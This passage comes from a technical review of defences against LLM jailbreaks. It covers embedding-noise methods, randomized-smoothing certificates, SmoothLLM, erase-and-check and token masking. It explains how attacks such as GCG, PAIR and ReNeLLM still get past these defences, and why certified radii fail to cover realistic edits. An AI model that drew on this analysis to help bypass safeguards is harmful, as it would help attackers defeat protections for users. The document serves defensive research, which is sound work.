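If the judge mistook all kinds of harmless answers for harmful ones equally often, a model that never gave a harmful answer would score 11.6%. RESTA's measured rates of 2% and 0% show that the judge seldom makes this mistake on plain refusals. Its errors presumably come mostly from borderline answers, so one formula can't correct all the published rates. A gap of a few points between two defences could come from the judge if one produces more borderline answers.

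The 150-token limit on answers, JailbreakBench's default, probably favours RESTA. An undefended model that complies usually does so from the start, so the limit hides few of these cases. With RESTA, the model gets the original jailbreak prompt back after 20 tokens, so it could refuse at first and comply later, but the test would detect this only if it happened within the next 130 tokens. Hase and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens for answers to AlpacaEval, so this problem doesn't affect their tests of ordinary requests. Repeating the attacks with the longer limit would show how many early refusals last.

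JailbreakBench also includes a test of false refusals that would suit these defences. It pairs each harmful goal with a harmless request on the same topic, such as describing businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Neither RESTA's developers nor Lin and colleagues report results on these requests. Without a defence, Vicuna refused 9% of them and Llama-2 more than 60%. Noise may work so well on Llama-2 partly because the model already refuses so often, so an operator whose model refuses less often can't count on the same results.

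### Newer models

Vicuna and Llama-2 date from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Newer models already resist many of the old attacks, according to *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a defence that adjusts a model's internal computation without adding noise. With no defence added, Qwen3.5-9B blocked an average of 94.6% of prompts across seven kinds of jailbreak, Qwen3-8B blocked 66.7% and Gemma3-4B blocked 42.7%.

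The averages hide large differences between attacks. Without an added defence, Qwen3-8B blocked 98% of GCG prompts but only 10% of prompts from ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it inside another task. Even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 blocked only 30% of the ReNeLLM prompts. Noise works best against GCG, where these models have little room to improve. The attacks that still get through depend on meaning, and RESTA is weakest against those. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, so these figures are also weak evidence of how the models would fare against a determined attacker.

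Almost no published studies test embedding noise on open-weight models from 2025 or 2026. One exception is Lin and colleagues' test of their noise search on Qwen3-8B. They report an 87% success rate, but they don't say which attacks they used or how often the model refused without the search. If the 87% counts all attack prompts, and not only those that had succeeded without the search, much of it could come from refusals the model would have made anyway, since Qwen3-8B blocked two-thirds of Dang and colleagues' prompts with no defence added.

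RESTA has no published results on models as recent as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Pratap and colleagues did test newer models, but only with defences that change the text. FAR.AI got Kimi K3.1 Pro to comply with nearly all harmful requests, which shows that large current models still need protection from jailbreaks. A useful test would start with attacks that already work on such a model and let the attacker keep revising them with the noise switched on.

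## What a proof for Gaussian embedding noise would guarantee

Testing can expose weaknesses in a defence, but it can't show that none remain. A certificate would hold against every attack within a stated limit, including those not yet invented. The obvious starting point for embedding noise is the randomized smoothing theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They had image classifiers in mind, but it applies to any system that takes a list of numbers and returns a label.

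A chat model returns text, so an operator first has to turn its behaviour into a label. One way is to put a gate in front of the model. The operator adds isotropic Gaussian noise to the user's embeddings, lets the model write the opening of a reply, and uses a fixed rule to label that opening as a refusal or a non-refusal. The operator repeats this with many independent draws of noise, and the gate rejects the prompt with a standard message if more than half of the openings are refusals.

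### The theorem for a two-way decision

Join all the user's embeddings into one long vector e, and let p be the probability that a single noisy copy of e produces a refusal. If p is above one half, the gate also refuses e + δ for every change δ with

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

‖δ‖ measures the combined size of the changes to all tokens. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. The right-hand side is the certified radius. If the model refuses nine in ten noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and with σ = 0.04 the radius is 0.051. The radius shrinks to zero as p falls to one half.

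The theorem requires no assumptions about the model's architecture or training, and it holds even if the model picks its words at random. It also holds however the attacker found δ, even if they knew the weights and the noise scale. It applies only while the gate is running, so it doesn't cover an attacker who runs their own copy of the model.

A certificate applies to wrong decisions as well as right ones. If the model usually complies with a harmful request, the same theorem proves that it will still comply after small changes to the wording.

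### Why it holds

Suppose we know only that the model refuses a share p of the noisy copies of e. It may refuse a smaller share of the noisy copies of e + δ, because they are spread around a different point. To find out how much smaller, we can look for the model that refuses the smallest share around e + δ while still refusing a share p around e. That model refuses at the points where noise around e + δ is least likely to land, relative to noise around e.

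The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, identifies those places. They are the points x with the lowest likelihood ratio γ(x), which is the probability density of the noise around e + δ divided by the density of the noise around e. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out this version of the argument in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. For Gaussian noise of the same scale around both points,

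log γ(x) = [δ·(x − e) − ‖δ‖²/2] / σ²,

which depends only on how far x lies from e in the direction of δ. The worst model therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It refuses everything on the near side and complies with everything beyond.

For such a model to refuse a share p of the noise around e, its boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from e. Moving the prompt towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ lowers the share of refusals to

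Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other model with the same p refuses e + δ at least this often.

Nobody can improve on this radius without knowing more about the model, because a model with a flat boundary changes its decision at that distance. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing such a model changes none of its decisions. This agrees with the earlier finding that noise can't reliably stop an attack that has crossed a flat boundary.

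### Estimating p from samples

An operator can't compute p exactly for a large model and has to estimate it from n noisy copies. Even if all n copies refuse, the true p may be slightly below 1. A model with refusal probability p produces n refusals in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a small error rate α gives a lower bound on p of α^(1/n), with confidence 1 − α. The table shows the resulting radius when every copy refuses.

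| Noisy copies | Confidence | Lower bound on p | Certified radius | Radius at σ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.74 | 0.65σ | 0.026 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.501 | 0.003σ | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.993 | 2.46σ | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.9993 | 3.20σ | 0.128 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.152 |

Ten copies, the number that RESTA uses, give a certified radius close to zero at 99.9% confidence even when all ten refuse, because a fair coin also lands heads ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts. At 95% confidence, ten refusals give a radius of 0.026. If one of the ten copies complies, the radius falls to 0.011. If two comply, the lower bound on p drops below one half and there is no certificate.

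Raising the number of copies from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the radius by only about half. With openings of 20 tokens, 100,000 copies take two million token steps per prompt. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples for each picture from ImageNet, a standard image collection, which took 110 seconds per picture with a network far smaller than any current chat model.

An operator could certify a list of harmful requests in advance and let the live gate vote over fewer copies. But near the edge of the radius the true share of refusals may be only just above one half, and a vote of ten copies would then be close to a coin toss. To leave a margin, the operator can ask how far the prompt can move before the share of refusals might drop below some threshold τ. Delattre and colleagues give that distance as

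σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With 100,000 unanimous samples and τ = 0.9, the radius at σ = 0.04 falls from 0.152 to 0.101, and within it a vote over ten copies produces a refusal at least 99.8% of the time. An operator could instead reject a prompt whenever more than a tenth of its copies produce refusals. This would raise the radius to 0.20 but reject more ordinary requests.

### How far a radius of 0.15 reaches

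By the earlier estimate for Vicuna-13B, swapping one token for an unrelated one moves the prompt by about 1.5, or √2 times a typical embedding's length. That is ten times the best radius in the table. Changing 20 tokens, as a GCG string might, moves it √20 times as far, or about 6.8. The certificate therefore doesn't cover any change an attacker could make by typing, unless the tokens swapped have nearly identical embeddings.

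Taking more samples won't extend the guarantee far enough to cover one token swap. At σ = 0.04, that would require Φ⁻¹(p) to be about 38, and confirming a p that high would take more than 10³⁰⁰ samples.

The alternative is to add stronger noise. With 100,000 unanimous samples, a radius of 1.5 requires a σ of 0.40, and a radius of 6.8 requires 1.8. Even a σ of 0.40 is ten times that of the isotropic noise that stopped nearly all GCG prompts on Vicuna, and it moves every token's embedding by about 26 times the embedding's length. Vicuna would presumably write gibberish at that noise level, so there would be no refusals to count.

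Cohen and colleagues faced the same trade-off with images, even though they trained their classifiers on noisy ones. With σ = 0.25, they certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, and ordinary accuracy was 67%. For a radius of 3.0, they needed σ = 1.00. They then certified correct labels for 12% of images, and ordinary accuracy was 44%.

The trade-off is harsher for text because token embeddings are so far apart. At σ = 0.04, the original tokens can still be recovered from the noisy embeddings, as they must be for the model to process ordinary questions. But if the model can also recover a swapped token, a proof that treats the model as a black box can't rule out that the swap changes its answer.

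Attacks beyond the certified radius can still fail. The same noise stopped nearly all GCG prompts on Vicuna, even though those prompts are much further from the plain request than any certified radius. The theorem gives the minimum protection for the worst possible model, and Vicuna evidently does better than that. The evidence for this extra protection comes from experiments, which have the weaknesses already described.

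Gaussian noise is well defined for embeddings, though not for tokens. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reject it for text, calling its assumptions "ill-defined for token inputs" because a vocabulary is a set of separate items. Adding 0.3 to token number 3,417 doesn't produce another token. But an operator adds the noise after the table lookup, where every input is a vector e and e + z is also a vector. The theorem holds for every δ, including those that turn one token's embedding into another's. The difficulty is that these δ are so long. Cheng and colleagues avoid it by hiding random tokens and counting how many the attacker may change, which is a different kind of guarantee.

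Small distances matter more for images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. A radius of 1.0 in Cohen and colleagues' units covers changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255 to 1,000 pixels. The closest equivalent for a language model is a service that accepts embeddings directly. There, a radius of 0.15 would cover prompts of up to about eight tokens with each token shifted by 0.05, the size used in the adversarial training described earlier. But an attacker who can submit embeddings has no reason to stay within the radius.

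### Why RESTA has no certificate

Hase and colleagues describe RESTA as inspired by randomized smoothing but don't claim a certificate for it. RESTA differs from the gate in several ways.

Voting token by token is the least serious. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for more than two labels, with a radius of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up. Each possible next token can serve as a label. If a change to the prompt is too small to alter the first vote, the second vote starts from the same first token, and so on. With isotropic noise and enough copies, the smallest of the 20 radii would therefore cover the whole protected opening.

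That smallest radius could be tiny for reasons unrelated to safety. If the model continues 60% of copies with "cannot" and 40% with "can't", the radius at that token is 0.25σ, or 0.01 at σ = 0.04, though it refuses either way. The gate avoids this by giving both openings the same label.

Returning to the clean prompt does more damage, because the theorem has no bearing on anything the model writes after the noise is gone.

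RESTA's noise is a further obstacle. The theorem needs the same Gaussian noise around the original prompt and the altered one. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the requirement more generally, defining a smoothing guarantee in terms of a distance between two noise distributions. If the distributions overlap heavily, the model's behaviour under one limits its behaviour under the other. If they hardly overlap, it could refuse everywhere in one and comply everywhere in the other. Only isotropic noise meets the theorem's condition:

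- Hard directional noise keeps a noisy embedding on the line that runs through the original embedding and zero. A different token normally has a different line, and the two lines meet only at zero. The theorem still covers changes in an embedding's length, but swapping tokens changes its direction.
- Orthogonal noise keeps a noisy embedding on a flat surface at right angles to the original. Another token's surface is tilted differently, and a random draw has zero probability of landing exactly where the two cross.
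- Soft directional noise is Gaussian, but its standard deviation in coordinate i is σ|uᵢ|, which changes with the embedding. One could still work out a likelihood ratio. However, differences in spread add up over thousands of coordinates, so the distributions for two unrelated tokens would barely overlap.

Orthogonal noise shows that a certificate can have little to do with measured performance. It is almost identical to isotropic noise and worked equally well against GCG, but the certificate doesn't hold without the tiny part it leaves out. Every setting in Hase and colleagues' main comparison uses hard, soft or orthogonal noise, so none meets the theorem's conditions, even for the protected opening.

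Attackers also add tokens, but δ is defined only when both prompts have the same length. An operator could pad every request to a fixed length and treat a 20-token suffix as replacing 20 filler tokens, which gives a distance of about 6.8 if the fillers have ordinary embeddings. Inserting a word at the start can give a larger distance, because it shifts every later token by one position. In a 50-token request, this would count as about 50 swaps, a distance of nearly 11.

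The certificate starts from a prompt that the gate refuses and covers its neighbours, but a rewritten request has no nearby original. A PAIR prompt of 100 tokens may match the plain request behind it at hardly any token positions, which would put the two about 15 apart in embedding space, a hundred times the best certified radius. A persuasive story written from scratch has no plain version to certify from.

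The operator also sees only the prompt that arrives, not the original. Suppose the gate lets a prompt through and certifies that decision with a radius of 0.15. This proves that the gate would let through every prompt within 0.15 of it. The same is true of nearly any text, because no other text is that close to it.

### Text classifiers certified with embedding noise

The theorem is easier to apply to models that classify text. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) certified classifiers for news topics, product reviews and film reviews against several kinds of edit. They used an LSTM (a small recurrent network) and BERT (a language model much smaller than today's chat models). Their certificate for inserted words relies on Gaussian noise in the embeddings.

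To handle texts of different lengths, the method pads or cuts each text to a fixed number of tokens and treats all its embeddings as one long vector. It also shuffles the entire text at random before classifying it, so that an inserted word doesn't displace everything after it. The original word order then makes no difference, and inserting a word is equivalent to replacing the word or padding that it pushes off the end. The size of the change is the distance between those two embeddings.

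Shuffling words does little harm when the answer depends mostly on which words appear. BERT's certified accuracy against insertions was 84% to 94%, depending on the dataset and the noise, compared with ordinary accuracy of 92% to 94% without noise. But a request to a chat model would often be unintelligible with its words in random order.

These accuracy figures appear to count certificates of any size, so the radii are more informative. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances from 65,713 words to their nearest neighbours. In BERT's embedding space, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of words drawn from the five nearest neighbours and about 11% of those drawn from the 50 nearest. For the LSTM, a radius of 0.2 covers about 7% of words drawn from the three nearest. So even in this favourable setting, a typical certificate is too small to cover replacing one word with an arbitrary other word.

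Zhang and colleagues present these percentages as the share of insertions that a model can withstand, but the percentages fit substitutions better. Under the paper's definition, the relevant distance for an insertion is between the new word and whatever it displaces, which will rarely be one of the new word's close neighbours.

Zhang and colleagues also trained their classifiers on noisy embeddings, which is training that an ordinary chat model lacks. They used σ between 0.5 and 1.5 for BERT, and 100,000 samples for each certificate. At σ = 1.5, BERT at first scored 50% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, no better than guessing. Starting from a version already trained on weak noise raised this to 84%. An operator could try similar training on a chat model so that it tolerates a larger σ, but the model would have to learn to write good answers under the noise, or at least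 to refuse reliably, rather than to choose between two labels.

### The nearest results for generative models

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the theorem to a model that writes answers. A second model judges each complete answer as harmful or harmless, and the certificate covers the majority verdict. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, which reads images and text, with Google's Gemma 2 as the judge. The attack they wanted to stop alters an image so that the model complies with a harmful written request. They added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image but not to the text.

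With 100 noisy images, they got an average radius about 60% as large as with 1,000 and about half as large as with 10,000. The table of unanimous samples above has nearly the same proportions. On four data-centre graphics cards, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. That is fast enough to compute a modest certificate for a single image, but not for every message to a busy service. One of the four requests they show in detail got no certificate because the model mostly answered it harmfully.

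The judge can make mistakes, so Seferis and colleagues derive a correction. If the judge gives the wrong verdict on a share ε of answers of either kind, and q is a lower bound on the rate at which it reports the majority verdict, then the true rate is at least

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

When q is above one half, this is never less than q, and they conclude that an operator can ignore the judge's errors as long as ε is below one half. The conclusion depends on the judge being as likely to fail a harmless answer as to pass a harmful one. Suppose that 30% of the answers are harmless and the judge passes all of them, along with 40% of the harmful ones. It would then classify a majority of the answers, 58%, as harmless, with an overall error rate of 28%. The certificate would still be valid for the judge's verdict, but most of the answers would be harmful.

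Seferis and colleagues mention in passing that an operator could apply Gaussian noise to text in the embedding space, but they do not certify robustness to any changes to text. In their conclusion, they call the choice of a distribution for noisy prompts an open problem, because text has no direct analogue of Gaussian noise.

Delattre and colleagues do cover text, for a safety filter that reads a picture and a caption together. Some memes combine a harmless picture and a harmless sentence into something hateful, so the filter has to judge the pair. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the picture and randomly changes the caption's tokens. The certificate covers changes to both at once, up to a stated number of tokens in the caption and a stated distance for the picture.

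They also prove that separate certificates for text and image don't in general combine into a joint one. An attacker could stay within both limits and still change the verdict, because the worst case trades one kind of change off against the other. *Text-CRS* combines separate certificates for word order and embeddings, but it assumes a complete shuffle, which gives the same distribution of word orders whatever the original order.

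Delattre and colleagues count changed tokens instead of measuring the distances between embeddings, which are large, so their result can't be used to certify embedding noise. It also covers a filter's verdict rather than a written answer. No published work seems to certify a chat model's refusals by adding Gaussian noise to its text embeddings.

### Bounding the model's own sensitivity

Another kind of proof needs no noise or sampling. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than Lr. If the model's score for refusing exceeds its score for complying by m, and the gap between the scores has Lipschitz constant L as a function of the embeddings, then no change to the embeddings shorter than m/L can reverse the decision.

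Attention makes a useful L hard to obtain. It compares two tokens by multiplying vectors that both depend on the input, so the result can change more steeply as the vectors get longer, with no finite limit over all possible inputs. Llama-type models normalise the vectors first, which caps their length, but normalising can magnify small changes to short vectors. By the RMSNorm formula given earlier, normalising a 5,120-dimensional embedding of length 1.08 magnifies any small perpendicular change about 65 times, before the learned multipliers. For embeddings near zero, the factor is over 300.

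The limits for successive layers then multiply. If each of 32 layers could at most double a change, the combined limit would be a factor of more than four billion, and the certified distance would be negligible. Cohen and colleagues describe such bounds as very loose for expressive networks. A bound that applies only near one prompt could be much tighter, but they call it intractable to compute for neural networks in general.

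A better proof would not make an undefended model robust. GCG strings get Vicuna to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, so no correct bound for those requests can cover those strings.

The gate already has a Lipschitz bound that doesn't depend on the model's layers. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed refusal probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which is 25 at σ = 0.04. This bound restates the smoothing theorem and gives the same radius. An analysis of attention could enlarge the radius only by proving that a particular model's refusal probability changes more slowly than the noise alone guarantees.

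## Guarantees offered for defences that change the text

The Gaussian certificate's radius is too small to cover even one swapped token. Defences that change characters or tokens avoid this problem because their guarantees are stated in numbers of edits rather than embedding distance, so a guarantee for two tokens covers changes an attacker could type. Embedding noise would have to match these guarantees, although some of them rest on assumptions that an attacker can violate.

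### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, analyse a prompt made of a harmful request followed by an attack string of the kind GCG produces. They call the string k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters have changed, and succeeds whenever fewer have. Whether the attack succeeds on a noisy copy of the prompt then depends only on how many of the string's characters have changed.

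Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the string, and the noise replaces M characters chosen at random. The number X that land in the string has the probabilities

P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Each noisy copy stops the attack with probability α, which is P(X ≥ k) with a small correction for characters that the noise replaces with themselves. SmoothLLM stops the attack if at least half of its copies do. The earlier vote calculation gives the probability of this from α, with ties counted as refusals.

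The prompts that Robey and colleagues built for Llama-2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. With 10% noise, 16 characters change, about nine of them in the string. If at least eight characters in the string must change to stop the attack (k = 8), a single copy stops it about 78% of the time and ten copies stop it about 99% of the time. With 5% noise, only eight characters change. All eight would have to land in the string, which happens less than 1% of the time, so the vote would almost never stop the attack. An operator can't know k for a new prompt, so they can't tell which of these cases applies.

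Robey and colleagues describe k-instability as a simplifying assumption, and their guarantee follows if it holds. But this assumes most of what a defence needs to show, which is that an attack fails when noise changes its text. An attacker can look for a string that still works after more changes, or send a PAIR prompt, which has no separate adversarial string.

The evidence that attackers can't do this is mixed. Robey and colleagues ran GCG against a version of SmoothLLM that smooths over tokens, then tried the resulting strings on the real defence. They worked no better than ordinary GCG strings, which succeeded less than 1% of the time at the best settings. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, used a stronger search on 50 harmful requests. With SmoothLLM in place, refusal rates on three models were only 62% to 68%. Some of the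 remaining answers may have been harmless, because the judge looked only for refusal phrases. But Chen and colleagues warn that randomness can hamper the search, so a better attack might succeed more often.

The proof also covers only the version of SmoothLLM that answers from a noisy copy. To improve ordinary answers, Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that answers from the original prompt unless every copy produces a jailbreak. As described, this variant would give the model the attacker's original prompt when the noise had stopped the attack. They report that it was about as robust as the standard version, so the description probably leaves out a step.

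### Attacks that usually fail

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after k changes. They altered GCG and PAIR prompts for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna, and measured how the attack success rate fell as more characters changed. It dropped quickly at first, then levelled off above zero. They fitted the curve

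ASR(i) = a e^(−bi) + c,

where i is the number of changed characters and c is the level at which the curve flattens out. For GCG on Llama-2 with scattered changes, a was 0.292, b was 0.376 and c was 0.013.

They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker assumption. A string is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. A single copy then stops the attack with probability

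α ≥ (1 − ε) P(X ≥ k).

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an operator accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted curve falls below 5% at six changed characters, so k is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including the 100 in the string, and the noise changes 24 of them. At least six of the changes land in the string about 98% of the time, which makes α at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies to stop 95% of attacks. By their formula, two would be enough if ties count as refusals, and ten would stop more than 99.99%.

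That last figure is too optimistic, because the formula uses the ε of the particular string being sent, while the fitted curve is an average over many strings. If every string survives 5% of noise draws, voting stops nearly all of them. But if one string in 20 survives every draw and the others survive none, the average is still 5%, and voting stops only 95% of the strings however many copies the operator uses.

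The result also depends on the kind of noise. When the noise overwrote a continuous stretch of text, the fitted success rate for GCG on Llama-2 levelled off at 4.3%. It didn't fall to 5% until 28 characters had changed, more than the 24 that the noise changes in the example. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that an operator would have to refit the curve for each model and attack, and they assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. Their formula is therefore best read as a forecast of how well a familiar kind of attack will work, not as a limit on what a new attack could do.

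### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the one on the noise search, adds a repair step to SmoothLLM. The defence garbles characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then turns the copy back into normal text by correcting its spelling, translating it, summarising it or applying one of four other operations. It picks the operation at random or with a small trained network. The model answers every repaired copy, and the defence follows the majority of the answers.

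Their theorem applies to any defence of this kind. Let α be the probability that one noisy copy produces a refusal. If

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N),

then at least half of N independent copies produce refusals with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.05, α has to be at least 0.89 with 10 copies and 0.62 with 100.

The result follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results is likely to fall from its expected value. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Lin and colleagues say that an operator must meet it. An exact calculation shows that an α of about 0.70 is enough with 10 copies and about 0.58 with 100, if ties count as refusals.

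In either form, the theorem shows that using more copies makes a clear majority more reliable. It doesn't account for an attacker or limit how much an altered prompt can change α. If someone rewrites a request until only 40% of its noisy copies produce refusals, the defence refuses it about 37% of the time with 10 copies and about 3% with 100. The Gaussian theorem does limit how much a small change to the prompt can reduce the share of refusals.

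Lin and colleagues try to relate α to the noise strength q, the fraction of the prompt that the noise changes. They write

α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq

and call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it would give α(q) ≤ α(0) + Lq. Their inequality instead sets a minimum rate at which refusals must grow. That is a separate assumption, and a persuasive prompt whose meaning survives the noise could break it.

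Assuming that α(0) is zero, they conclude that the noise must satisfy

q ≥ (1/2L) (1 + √((2/N) ln(1/ε))).

With a true Lipschitz constant, this formula gives the least noise that could bring α up to the threshold, but that much noise may not be enough. In Lin and colleagues' version, L is the minimum rate at which refusals grow. If that rate held all the way to q = 1, L could be at most 1, because α is a probability. With 10 copies and ε = 0.05, the operator would then have to change at least 89% of the prompt. A steeper rise over a short range would require less noise, but Lin and colleagues don't measure L. Without that measurement, their explanation that the repair step helps by increasing L is only an interpretation.

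The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. With the trained network choosing the repairs, the defence cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 95% to 0% and PAIR's from 98% to 20%. The model's accuracy at following instructions fell from 38.1% to 36.7%, whereas with SmoothLLM it was 19.8%. When Lin and colleagues reran PAIR against the defended model, it succeeded 22% of the time. These are good results for a defence against fluent attacks, but the model presumably complies with most noisy copies of the prompts that still succeed, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for those prompts.

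### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defence with a guarantee that holds for every attack of a certain form. The operator deletes tokens from the prompt in every way the defence allows, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the operator rejects the prompt.

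Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end. If the operator deletes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, one of the shortened versions must be P. The filter flags it, so the attack fails. This holds however the attacker found the added tokens and whether or not they knew the defence, and the proof needs no sampling.

This guarantee is much stronger than one based on a vote because a single flagged version is enough to reject the prompt. Kumar and colleagues can use this one-sided rule because they only need to stop harmful prompts from passing as safe. Nobody is likely to attack a harmless prompt to get it rejected.

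The guarantee covers only the harmful requests that the filter catches when they arrive undisguised. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, prompted to act as a classifier, caught 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, caught all 120 requests held back for testing. This doesn't show that the filter is perfect, because one that missed one request in 40 would still catch all 120 about 5% of the time. More importantly, an attacker chooses the wording of P and can look for a harmful request that the filter misses, which the guarantee wouldn't cover.

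The guarantee also doesn't apply to prompts that lack an intact copy of the request P. PAIR rewrites the request, so no deletion can recover P. If a single word of P changes, the guarantee fails unless the filter would have caught the altered request.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Take a 40-token request with 20 tokens added:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check |
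|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | nearly 8 quadrillion |

In tests by Kumar and colleagues on ordinary prompts, the DistilBERT version took about 0.3 seconds per prompt to check for a block of up to 20 tokens. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds with a limit of two tokens, 4.6 seconds with four and 28 seconds with six. The guarantee is therefore practical against GCG strings at the end of a prompt, but hardly so against more than a few scattered tokens.

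Each extra version is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. Deleting the end of "How do I pick a lock if I have lost my key?" leaves "How do I pick a lock", which a filter might reject. With up to 20 tokens deleted from the end, the filters passed about 97% to 98% of the harmless prompts that Kumar and colleagues generated with ChatGPT. On a test of instruction-following, however, Lin and colleagues found that erase-and-check cut Vicuna-7B's accuracy from 38.1% to 19.3%. Lin and colleagues may have used a different filter or a different form of deletion.

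Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of GCG attacks aimed at the filter. That is well above the 30% chance of checking the exact original request, so the filter must often have flagged a request with part of the attack string still attached. Another version multiplies each of the filter's input embeddings by a number between 0 and 1, and uses gradients to search for multipliers that make the filter flag the prompt. This resembles the noise search, but it relies on the filter's output instead of the chat model's refusals.

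### Hiding random tokens

A guarantee against substitutions must hold when an attacker changes part of the original request. Cheng and colleagues provide such a guarantee by hiding tokens at random, a method they call Certified Semantic Smoothing. They keep the system prompt and template intact, choose k of the user's N tokens at random, and stop the model from attending to the others. The chosen tokens keep their original positions, which deleting the others would change. The operator repeats this with many random choices and decides by majority vote whether to refuse or comply. As with embedding noise, the operator must control inference.

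A hidden token can't influence the reply. If an attacker changes r tokens, the chance that a random choice hides all of them is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

In those cases the model receives the same input as it would have without the attack. In the worst case, it complies every time at least one changed token is visible, which reduces the share of refusals by at most 1 − ρ. If p is the share of refusals before the attack, the majority is therefore certain to survive if

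p − (1 − ρ) > 1/2, or p > 3/2 − ρ.

For a prompt of 40 tokens with 10 kept, this gives:

| Tokens changed | Chance that all are hidden | Refusal share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | above 0.75 |
| 2 | 56% | above 0.94 |
| 3 | 41% | above 1.09, which is impossible |

The bound makes no assumption about how the attack works, and unlike the Gaussian certificate it covers whole-token swaps, but only up to two of them. It also requires the model to refuse reliably when three-quarters of the request is missing. The proof covers only substitutions, which keep the prompt the same length, although Cheng and colleagues also mention insertions and deletions when they describe the attacker.

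### An error in the published condition

Cheng and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the margin, which is the probability of refusal minus the probability of compliance, or 2p − 1. They print the condition as

margin > 1 − 2ρ,

whereas the bound above is equivalent to

margin > 2 − 2ρ.

The printed condition is too weak. Suppose the model refuses every copy of a 40-token request that keeps only 10 of the tokens, so the margin is 1. An attacker then changes three tokens, and the model complies with any copy that contains at least one of them. It now refuses only 41% of the copies and complies with the majority. Yet the printed condition requires only a margin above 0.18, so it would certify the request as safe.

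The proof in the paper is correct up to its last step, which wrongly infers the printed condition from a margin above 2(1 − ρ). A later proposition about small values of k uses the correct form. The error seems to be more than a misprint, because the printed condition appears again in the algorithm that computes the certified radius, and the reported radii are too large for the correct bound.

The table compares those radii with the largest radius each condition could certify for a prompt of any length. It uses the 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence that Cheng and colleagues specify, and assumes that every sample is a refusal.

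| Tokens kept | Limit under the correct bound | Limit under the printed condition | Reported median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 90 | 28 |
| 30% | 1 | 26 | 21 |
| 50% | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| 70% | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The correct bound can't certify anything if the operator keeps half the tokens or more, because any one changed token is visible at least half the time. Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70%, and report that 73.5% of requests were certified against five changes at that setting. At 50% and 70%, the median radii exceed even what the printed condition allows, so the misprint alone doesn't explain them. The paper's main comparison gives an even larger average radius of 14.6 tokens for GCG prompts at 70%.

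The attack success rates don't depend on the certificate. Cheng and colleagues report that with 70% of the tokens kept, GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2% and AutoDAN's from 72.1% to 1.5%. These may be good results, but other figures in the paper also conflict. Accuracy on ordinary questions at this setting is 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, though the paper describes both as MMLU results. An independent test would be more useful than further analysis of these numbers.

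### Training a model to read incomplete prompts

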